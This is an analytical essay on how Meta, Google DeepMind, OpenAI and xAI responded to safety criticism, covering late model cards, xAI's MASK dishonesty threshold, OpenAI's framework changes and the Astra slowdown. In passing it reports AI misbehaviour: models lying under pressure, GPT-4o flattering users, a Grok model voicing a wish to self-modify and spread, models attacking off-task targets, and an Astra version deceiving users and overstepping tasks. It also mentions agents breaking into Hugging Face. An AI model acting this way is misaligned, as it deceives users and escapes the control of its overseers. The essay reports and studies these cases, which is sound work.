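Concessions can also be expensive when they reduce advertising revenue. Meta projected that 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, according to documents described in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Removing them all would have cost Meta billions of dollars, while deleting a few paragraphs from its chatbot rules cost it almost nothing. A company that compared these costs would seem responsive to criticism of its chatbot but hardened to criticism of its advertisements.

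Founder control better explains X's response. Losing advertisers hurt the company badly, and a chief executive who answered to an independent board would probably have had to win them back or resign. Musk owned most of X and had taken it private, so he could decide that defying advertisers was worth the lost revenue.

The hypothesis would be easier to test if Meta's responses had clearly changed while Zuckerberg's control stayed the same, and there are some signs that they did change. In 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused the data of millions of Facebook users, Zuckerberg apologized repeatedly and promised to hire thousands of people to work on safety. In 2024 he said he had been wrong to accept blame for problems that Facebook had not caused, and in January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking program. He may have learned that apologies did not satisfy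 his critics. But Trump, who had long accused Facebook of censoring conservatives, was about to return to the presidency, so Meta had a political reason to end the program regardless of what it had learned from earlier scandals.

Like Meta, Google depends on advertising, and its founders control most of the votes. Yet Google DeepMind has scored higher than Meta in every edition of the AI Safety Index, which suggests that those two features alone don't make a company defy safety critics. Meta's longer history of scandals could explain the gap. Leadership could also explain it, since Hassabis was worried about advanced AI long before Google bought his laboratory, while Meta put people with similar worries in charge only in 2025.

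## Missing safety reports at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI

Between March and July 2025, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI each released a model without a system card. These cases are easier to compare than most because critics made much the same complaint each time and anyone can check when a document appeared.

At the White House in July 2023, Google and OpenAI agreed to publish a report on every major new model more powerful than the existing state of the art. xAI did not sign that agreement, but at the Seoul summit in May 2024, all three companies promised to disclose what their models could do and how they had assessed the risks.

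### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, which anyone could use for free. The company said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins," so the White House promise almost certainly covered it. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google had still not published a model card two weeks after the release.

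Google gave two explanations. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming." The next day, Gemini's head of product, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that the release had no model card because Google considered it experimental. That is a poor reason for a product open to the whole public, because calling a model experimental does not make it less dangerous, though it would be a good reason if Google had given the model to only a few hundred testers.

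Nolan and Kahn also asked whether government testers in Britain or the United States had examined the model, and Google did not answer. Google had given earlier Gemini models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. It had promised at Seoul to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in its risk assessments.

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, 22 days after releasing the model. The six-page card promised one detailed technical report for each family of models, and further reports on dangerous capabilities. Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" (*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025).

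Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager." He thought Google either had not finished its safety tests or was withholding the results until the model's full release. If he was right, either the public was using a model that Google had not fully tested, or outsiders could not check the tests until long after people had started using the model. Bankston also worried that a single report per model family would leave out versions that are adapted for tasks such as cybersecurity and can behave very differently from the original.

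The first version of the card did not mention outside testing. On April 28 Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them, according to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI.

Critics probably caused that addition, since it answered a specific complaint within 12 days and no law required it. The evidence that they caused Google to publish the card itself is weaker, because Google had called a report "forthcoming" a week before Fortune published its first article, although journalists were already asking about it. The complaints may still have led Google to publish the card sooner, since Doshi had said it would come with the full launch and Google published it while the model was still a preview.

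In June Google published a much longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). In July the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Google's account of its biological and chemical tests as moderately detailed and Anthropic's account for Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed. DeepSeek had disclosed no such tests. Google did eventually publish a respectable amount, but only after people had been using the model for nearly three months.

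### The parliamentarians' letter

Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter on August 29, 2025. PauseAI had organized the letter, and its British members had emailed their representatives to ask them to sign. Signatories included Des Browne, a former defense secretary who sits in the House of Lords.

The technical report was already public, so the parliamentarians concentrated on future models. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, lists their demands. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, which would have ended the exception for experimental releases. They also wanted it to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every release, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that had tested each model, with the dates of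 the tests.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers." This answered the question that it had avoided in April. But Google did not tell Fortune when AISI had done its tests, and AISI seems to have received the model only after the public did. Tests done after a release can still find faults, but they cannot influence the decision to release.

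PauseAI's charge was more careful than "breach of trust" suggests. It accused Google of violating only the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, since that promise set no deadline for publishing the results. But it thought Google had explicitly broken its promise to explain how governments were involved. Google's reply in August, five months after the release, partly fixed the second failure.

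The signatories had little power over Google because they were a small minority of Parliament and the promises they cited were voluntary. But the letter embarrassed Google DeepMind, a London laboratory whose leader often speaks about the dangers of AI.

### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google released its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. Google wrote that its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) included more essential information than earlier cards. It also published a report on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, named after its Frontier Safety Framework. In that report, Google described how it works out which attackers a model could help, and acknowledged that its estimates of the possible harm were highly uncertain.

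Google still did not name its outside testers, although the parliamentarians had asked it to less than three months earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz could not see why, since named testers could have confirmed the basic facts of Google's account and said whether anything had alarmed them.

Google kept publishing in 2026, releasing the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) in February for an improved version of Gemini 3 Pro. In July, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro, consistent with the company's policy of one detailed report per model family.

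Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and made it generally available on October 13. Two hours after announcing the general release, Google published a post about its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

Google's full report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), runs to more than 90 pages, at least 15 times the length of the card that Bankston called meager. It has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Google also considered whether the model might recognize a test and deliberately do badly. Google found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but was not yet significantly speeding up the whole process.

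Google had a strong commercial reason to hurry this release. In September, Shao (2026) noted in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that the company was rapidly releasing small models but had yet to release its flagship. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described Google as trying to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays and a leadership shakeup at DeepMind. Even so, Google explained its safety work on the day of the October 2026 release, whereas in March 2025 it had released a model that led the benchmarks and left the safety documentation for later.

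The policy of publishing one detailed report per model family remains a weakness when models arrive this quickly. On October 28, 15 days after Argon's general release, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a stronger model and advertised its cybersecurity skills. Tests on Argon could not show how dangerous Carbon would be if a hacker used it.

Criticism also doesn't fully explain Google's new routine. Google had signed the EU's code of practice by the time Gemini 3 Pro appeared, and California required a report with each new frontier model by the time of Gemini 4. The company would soon have had to do what the parliamentarians asked anyway.

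### Google DeepMind as an intermediate case

Google's response was late and partial at first, then became routine. Google took 22 days to publish a model card with little detail, almost three months to publish a full report, and five months to confirm that AISI had tested the model. By comparison, OpenAI had released its former employees from their exit agreements within six days of the first news story. However, Google never attacked its critics, and it eventually published most of what they wanted.

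This is partly because DeepMind is a research laboratory. Its researchers already tested models for dangerous capabilities, and it had published a safety framework in May 2024, so Google mostly had to write up work it had already done. Critics could also quote specific wording from the framework and the Seoul promises. Researchers who have built careers on AI safety are likely to find a missing safety report embarrassing, although there is no public evidence that DeepMind's staff protested over this one.

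But the complaint about the missing model card could hardly hurt Google, DeepMind's owner, since few people consider model cards when choosing a search engine. A product manager, not a safety researcher, explained the missing card to the press, which may also be telling.

Google therefore had little to lose by publishing a safety report or by delaying it. A company in that position has no strong reason to refuse or to hurry, so it will probably publish when convenient until a law increases the penalty for being late. This explanation fits Google's record better than the idea that the company simply compromised between DeepMind's concern for safety and its own commercial interests.

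Google may have been slow to publish its safety report because many teams had to approve it, in which case the delay would reveal little about the company's attitude to critics. Slow approval would not explain why Google avoided naming its testers for months, since naming them takes very little time. Google may have promised some testers confidentiality, but it could have said so.

Meta also published a model card with little detail that spring, for Llama 4. It was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism.

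### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on Monday, April 14, 2025, two days before Google published its card. By Tuesday, OpenAI had told reporters that it would not publish a system card for the model. A spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, explained that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model," according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

OpenAI's excuse, which concerned the model's ability, was better than Doshi's excuse for Gemini, which concerned the stage of the release. The White House promise covered only models more powerful than the state of the art, and OpenAI's own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two on Wednesday with a full system card, in which it reported that its Safety Advisory Group had found neither model to be at the "High" level of risk for biological and chemical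 weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. If the stronger models were below that level, GPT-4.1 probably was too.

The argument has weaknesses. OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose safety tests had found some risks below the company's limit. Kahn and Nolan noted that outsiders could not tell whether the improvement had pushed GPT-4.1 past that limit. The results for o3 were reassuring, but they were only indirect evidence about GPT-4.1.

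Besides dangerous abilities, a system card describes how easily users can talk a model into helping with something harmful, and a less capable model can be worse in this respect. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported some safety scores that OpenAI released when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May. GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), which was worse than both o3 and GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap older model. It scored a much better 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people. A developer choosing between the models in April would have wanted both results.

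Another problem with letting a company decide which of its models are frontier models is that it can advertise a model as its best for programming, then call it ordinary when someone asks for the safety report. California's law avoids much of this problem by setting a threshold for the computing power used in training.

OpenAI never published the system card that critics requested for GPT-4.1, but it did cover at least one of that model's successors in a later card. The *GPT-5 System Card* lists the smallest GPT-5 model as the replacement for GPT-4.1-nano and includes an appendix with test results for the models that were not the card's main subject.

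### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, a day after an earlier version had called itself "MechaHitler" on X. There was no system card, and xAI had not published one for any previous model either.

Within about a week, safety researchers at two rival companies had complained. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote on X that "the way safety was handled is completely irresponsible." He said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's lack of safety reporting "reckless," Nolan reported, and wondered which tests the company had run and whether the results called for stronger safeguards. Both employers stood to gain if customers distrusted Grok, but anyone could check that the card was missing.

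Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4 but gave no results. The company evidently had findings it could have published, which in one way made its silence harder to defend. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed or would be published.

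xAI was much quicker to act when people noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. It said it had investigated immediately, explained the cause, changed the model's instructions and published the changes. xAI may have felt less need to hurry over the missing safety report because the omission did not make Grok look ridiculous in public.

xAI published its first model card, the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), on August 20, 42 days after releasing the model, along with a risk management framework. The company wrote in the card that its models "push the frontier of AI capabilities" and that it was therefore committed to reducing their risks. Having advertised Grok 4 as the best model in the world, xAI could not plausibly have argued, as OpenAI did, that its model was not a frontier model.

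The researchers' complaints may have encouraged xAI to publish, but it also had other reasons. In February it had released a draft framework and promised an updated version within three months, so the final version was about three months late. In July it had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice.

### Why critics found xAI's framework hollow

Critics objected most to the way xAI proposed to measure the risk of losing control of a model. The proposal relied on MASK, a set of questions that tests whether a model lies under pressure. In one example, the tester tells the model that it is a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, then has a tourist ask whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester also asks about the mammoths without the marketing role. An answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model otherwise appears to believe.

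xAI considered a model acceptable if it lied on fewer than half of the questions. A model that lied on 49 questions out of 100, told the truth on 15 and avoided answering the other 36 would pass. Grok 4's own rate was 43%, so the limit could not have delayed it.

Even a strict limit on MASK scores would miss the main danger. A model that invents mammoths because it was instructed to sell is being too obedient, whereas people who fear losing control of AI worry about a model with its own aims, which might behave perfectly whenever it suspects a test. Although a high score is a reason to distrust what a model says, a low score is almost no evidence that it lacks hidden aims.

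To its credit, xAI had at least set a numerical limit, so outsiders could check whether it kept its promise. About a week later, it released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Both points may be true, but the framework made no exception for either.

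xAI's promises about misuse and security also looked doubtful. The company had committed to keeping its models from answering more than one in 20 restricted requests, and it reported rates close to zero for Grok 4. The following week, critics found that the model would still explain how to make the nerve agent sarin when asked directly. xAI then blocked such requests, which suggests that its test questions had been too easy or too unlike real ones. It also claimed to be secure against theft by any motivated attacker other than a government. A week later, Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code base.

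One change to the Grok 4 model card recalls the dispute over Gemini. The first version named AISI as an outside tester, and within two days xAI had removed the name without announcing the change. The card still cited third-party testing as evidence that Grok 4 was worse at hacking than a human professional, but readers could no longer tell who had done the testing.

### xAI's model cards through 2026

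xAI could have stopped once the criticism died down, but it kept publishing. It produced another card within a month, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), and at least three more by August 2026.

xAI was late again with the model card for its next major model. Grok 4.20 appeared in beta on February 17, 2026, according to *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet*, but its card is dated April 7, seven weeks later. Whether or not xAI intended it, the "beta" label had the same effect as Google's "experimental" label.

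xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is only eight pages long, including the references, and does not name the outside testers. But it contains results that a company concerned only with its image would have left out. The dishonesty rate on MASK had fallen to 27%. On the other hand, when xAI gave the model instructions that encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of cases, twice the rate for Grok 4. It carried out 30% of the plainly malicious tasks in a test of AI agents. When xAI asked what it would do without any duties or constraints, the model expressed a wish to modify itself, increase its own intelligence and spread.

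By the summer xAI, now trading as SpaceXAI, was publishing model cards promptly. It released Grok 4.6 on August 12, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has the same date. The card is five times as long as the one for Grok 4.20. Five days after the release, the company revised the card and listed the corrections, including one to the MASK results. This was better practice than removing a tester's name without disclosing the change.

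The extra pages were mostly not about safety. SpaceXAI wrote that the card's "primary purpose" was to detail what the model can do. It spent 21 pages on abilities such as programming, office work and engineering, and 11 on cyberattacks, biology, jailbreaks and other safety subjects. Although longer, the August card covered less of the risk that Musk says he fears most. In April, xAI had tested whether Grok 4.20 would sabotage its users or xAI itself. The August card's contents list no such test. Under the model's behavior, they list only a version of MASK and a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

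Customers' needs may explain both the punctuality and the change of subject. SpaceXAI first offered Grok 4.6 to developers and businesses, and planned to add it to its consumer apps later. A company choosing a model for its engineers wants to know how well the model programs and whether it will help hackers, and has less use for a study of sabotage. Hall (2026), in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, thought the company seemed to be repairing Grok's reputation. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported that in September the company promoted Grok 4.7 partly on its safeguards, claiming record scores for blocking malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity.

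California's reporting duties also took effect in January 2026. These duties and xAI's new customers better explain its year of regular model cards than two researchers' posts in July 2025 do. Still, xAI has since filled the gap the posts described, at least in form.

### The three responses compared

The outcomes do not match the companies' usual reputations. OpenAI never published the missing card, though it had conceded quickly on its exit agreements. xAI ignored the press and has no evident safety team, but it published a card and has done so regularly since. OpenAI had a defensible excuse and was already publishing cards for its strongest models. Even a weak document was an improvement for xAI, which had published nothing before.

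In the table, the days run from each model's release to the first safety results that its developer published.

| Company and model | Complaint | Days to response | What the company published | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No card for a leading model already open to the public | 22 | A six-page card, then a longer report in June 2025 | Yes, with fuller reports for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon |
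| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | No card, because OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model | About 30 | Some test scores but no card | No card for GPT-4.1, but GPT-5's card also covered smaller models |
| xAI, Grok 4 | No card and no test results | 42 | A first card and a risk framework | Yes, at least until August 2026, though with less on loss of control |

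## Whether OpenAI became less sensitive as it commercialized

OpenAI yielded to criticism of its exit agreements in 2024 but not to criticism over the GPT-4.1 system card in 2025, which could mean that it was becoming less responsive. According to Leike and other former employees, OpenAI began as a cautious laboratory that listened to people who feared advanced AI, then cared less about what they thought as it gained customers and investors.

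The rival explanation is that OpenAI still reacts as fast as it ever did, but to different people, such as users, its own staff and officials who can block its plans. If OpenAI had become less sensitive to criticism in general, its responses to everyone should have become slower and rarer, whereas if it had started listening to different people, it should have answered some critics quickly and others hardly at all during the same period.

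### The staged release of GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. It released a much smaller version and called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment that might turn out to be wrong.

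OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says the staged release was meant to leave time between versions to study the risks and benefits. Researchers at Cornell University, for example, asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing, which scored 6.07 out of 10 for the May model, 6.72 for the August model and 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A weakness of this reasoning is that a developer who divides a release into enough steps can always find that the next one adds little danger.

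Much of the criticism came from people who wanted OpenAI to be more open. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the teaching group fast.ai, made a case for releasing the model, which its author thought others had neglected. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, copied GPT-2 and announced he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. He dropped the plan and later became a prominent campaigner against building superintelligence.

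GPT-2 is therefore a poor baseline for measuring how OpenAI responds to safety critics, because OpenAI restricted the model on its own initiative and its main critics thought it was being too careful. The episode shows that OpenAI was willing to be cautious when it had no product to sell. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary the following month, and in 2020 it began selling access to its models, so keeping a model's weights private also protected its business. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, left to found Anthropic.

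### The promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because the amount of computing power was fixed. If OpenAI's total had increased tenfold, the team's share would have fallen to 2%. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never came close to receiving the promised amount, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

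Sutskever and Leike announced their departures within hours of each other that month (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*). OpenAI closed the team less than a year after announcing it.

In July 2024 five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would keep the promise. On August 1 he answered on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. The original promise was for research on controlling future systems, but this one could also cover ordinary work such as stopping ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice. Altman gave no figures that would let anyone check whether OpenAI was meeting it.

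Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had left. OpenAI replied with a prosocial claim, saying it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems." In October Miles Brundage resigned, and OpenAI also closed his team, which had studied whether the company and the world were ready for advanced AI.

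The best evidence that OpenAI became less sensitive to criticism is that it broke its promise of computing power to the superalignment team, the researchers who worried most about catastrophe. But that same May, OpenAI quickly gave up its power over former employees' shares. Giving up computing power was much harder, because OpenAI also needed it to train and run its products.

### The framework clause

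On April 15, 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI added that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

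The reasoning is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent little harm. The objection is that this lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. A company can become less safe over time and still truthfully claim to be safer than its worst competitor.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained about another change. The new framework no longer required OpenAI to test versions of a model that had been further trained for particular tasks, and the company had left this out of its list of changes. OpenAI did not restore the requirement in response, and the competitor clause was still in the framework when the Future of Life Institute published its index in July 2026.

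The clause is a retreat, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI in particular had changed. Anthropic had given itself a similar exception six months earlier, and both companies cited what rivals might do.

### The over-flattering chatbot

Ten days after publishing the framework, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users talked to. The new version flattered people and agreed with almost anything. Users posted examples of it praising terrible business ideas and congratulating someone who had stopped taking medication. Altman acknowledged the problem on April 27, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update the next day, three days after completing the rollout.

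OpenAI later gave an unusually candid explanation. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have rewarded flattery. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because its automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. The company promised to treat such behavior in a model as a reason to block future releases.

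OpenAI released the update despite private complaints from its own testers, then withdrew it within days after users complained publicly. Withdrawing it was also easy because the previous version was still available.

Users can also push OpenAI in the other direction. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and within about a day OpenAI said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. The restored model did not include the flattering April update, but many safety critics thought even the ordinary GPT-4o encouraged unhealthy attachment.

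### Subpoenas to critical nonprofits

The subpoena that a sheriff's deputy delivered to Nathan Calvin was one of many from OpenAI. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received them, including the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. Nearly all had criticized the company or its restructuring. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring.

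OpenAI had some reason to suspect that Musk was behind its critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his lawsuit, and he had once given the Future of Life Institute millions of dollars. But Johnston and Calvin denied that Musk funded their groups, and OpenAI could have asked about funding without asking whom its critics had talked to.

When Calvin publicly described his subpoena in October 2025, Kwon defended OpenAI's conduct the same day. Joshua Achiam, a senior employee, objected and warned that OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one." The company made no concession to either man. On the scale of responses, this is a counter-attack, and OpenAI did nothing like it to GPT-2's critics. OpenAI had more to protect by 2025, since the groups it subpoenaed were trying to stop a restructuring on which billions of dollars depended.

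### The safety departures of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI closed the team that Achiam led, which promoted the company's mission, and moved its seven employees elsewhere. He became "chief futurist," according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. By mid-August he had left the company, as had three other people with senior safety or ethics jobs:

- Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams and once chaired the Safety Advisory Group
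- Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems
- Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, after less than a year

Heidecke left as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this would give safety researchers an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. According to The Next Web, critics say that a safety team inside the research division is less independent and has less power to delay a product. Both could be true, because researchers who help build a model may catch problems sooner but find it harder to insist on stopping.

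In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says nobody disputes that senior staff in separate teams now handle different dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI said these staff all report to Saachi Jain, Heidecke's successor. The dispute is mostly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

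These departures may not have been protests. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the wider turnover that summer, in which the chief revenue officer also left, mainly to a change of strategy before the expected share sale. Fortune (2026) noted that Heidecke left a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed the break-in at Hugging Face, so he was not reacting to the public scandal. None of the four seems to have publicly attacked the company on leaving, as Leike did. Still, OpenAI had lost much of its safety leadership shortly before its hardest decision about a model.

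### The decision to slow Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

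OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring of the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

On August 18 OpenAI also disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behavior, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also built a monitoring system that can alert staff to dangerous behavior, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it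 monitors. This figure is unrelated to the 20% in the superalignment promise.

Altman also said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment," according to Axios. A model that is good at hacking and ignores its instructions could do serious harm without a criminal directing it.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical but judged its safeguards good enough for release. One test used a simulated cybersecurity exercise with tempting targets outside the assigned task. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into those targets in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing the slowdown, and at first limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

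On September 9 OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that the absence of failures in its tests did not prove the model reliable in other settings. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so OpenAI might have more trouble noticing misbehavior.

### What caused the slowdown

OpenAI attributed the slowdown to test results and to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July, and the dates mostly support that explanation. The two-week training pause followed the break-in. The delay to Astra's release came a day after the test results, and OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level. Astra had not taken part in the break-in, so the break-in alone gave OpenAI no reason to treat the model as Critical.

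Criticism is a less likely cause of the pause itself. "Pacing the Frontier" had appeared on July 28, but it asked governments to act. The two-week pause was already over when OpenAI published its post on August 18, and the Financial Times had published its report on the preparedness team only about a day earlier. The report might have affected how much OpenAI chose to disclose.

Employees could have influenced the decision to pause without speaking publicly. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. This is plausible, since the company had just lost several safety leaders and hundreds of its employees had signed the petition. But it is an outsider's guess, and nobody has reported that researchers threatened to resign over Astra.

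Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Her praise is somewhat more credible because she had little reason to flatter OpenAI.

Delaying Astra cost OpenAI money. A cynic could still repeat Etzioni's complaint about fanfare, because declaring a model dangerously good at hacking also advertises it, and OpenAI considered sales of cybersecurity tools a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). But at its recent rate, OpenAI takes in nearly $4 billion every four weeks. If releasing Astra earlier would have raised that by even 1%, the delay cost about $40 million.

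### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to introduce in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked it to do without checking with them. Jain explained that OpenAI had to balance keeping a model within its task against the risk of making it lazy when it met difficulties.

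No critic had asked OpenAI to withhold this model, but the company was under pressure over its agents. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) lists other recent incidents, including breaches of an Australian health statistics site and American government websites. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel the release, because few businesses would want an agent that misreports its own work. The Wall Street Journal broke the story before OpenAI confirmed it, so the company is less likely to have canceled for publicity.

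In November, OpenAI let staff from four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These evaluators could test a model before employees use it widely. The change could outlast any single delay, though the program is a pilot and OpenAI could end it.

### The episodes in order

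The table adds episodes from other parts of OpenAI's history. The response time runs from the first prominent complaint to OpenAI's first substantial change, unless the table notes otherwise. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) describes another voluntary delay, of a model that anyone would be able to download. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, less than four weeks later.

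| Date and episode | Who complained | Response time | What changed | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019, GPT-2 | Researchers who wanted the full model | 9 months | Full release, in stages that OpenAI chose | Yes |
| May 2024, superalignment | Leike, then senators | 11 weeks | A broader promise that outsiders could not check | Unclear |
| May 2024, exit agreements | Journalists and employees | 6 days | Most former staff free to speak | Yes |
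| December 2024, restructuring | Former employees, researchers and two attorneys general | 4 months from the proposal | Nonprofit kept control | Yes, in a written agreement |
| April 2025, GPT-4.1 | Journalists and researchers | About 30 days | Some test scores | No card followed |
| April 2025, framework clause | Safety researchers | No concession | Nothing | Clause remained in July 2026 |
| April 2025, GPT-4o | Users | 3 days | Update withdrawn | Yes |
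| July 2025, downloadable model | Nobody in particular | Not applicable | Release delayed | Until August 2025 |
| August 2025, teenager's suicide | Parents, in a lawsuit | 7 days | Parental controls announced | Yes |
| August 2025, subpoenas | Nonprofits and a senior employee | No concession | Nothing | Not applicable |
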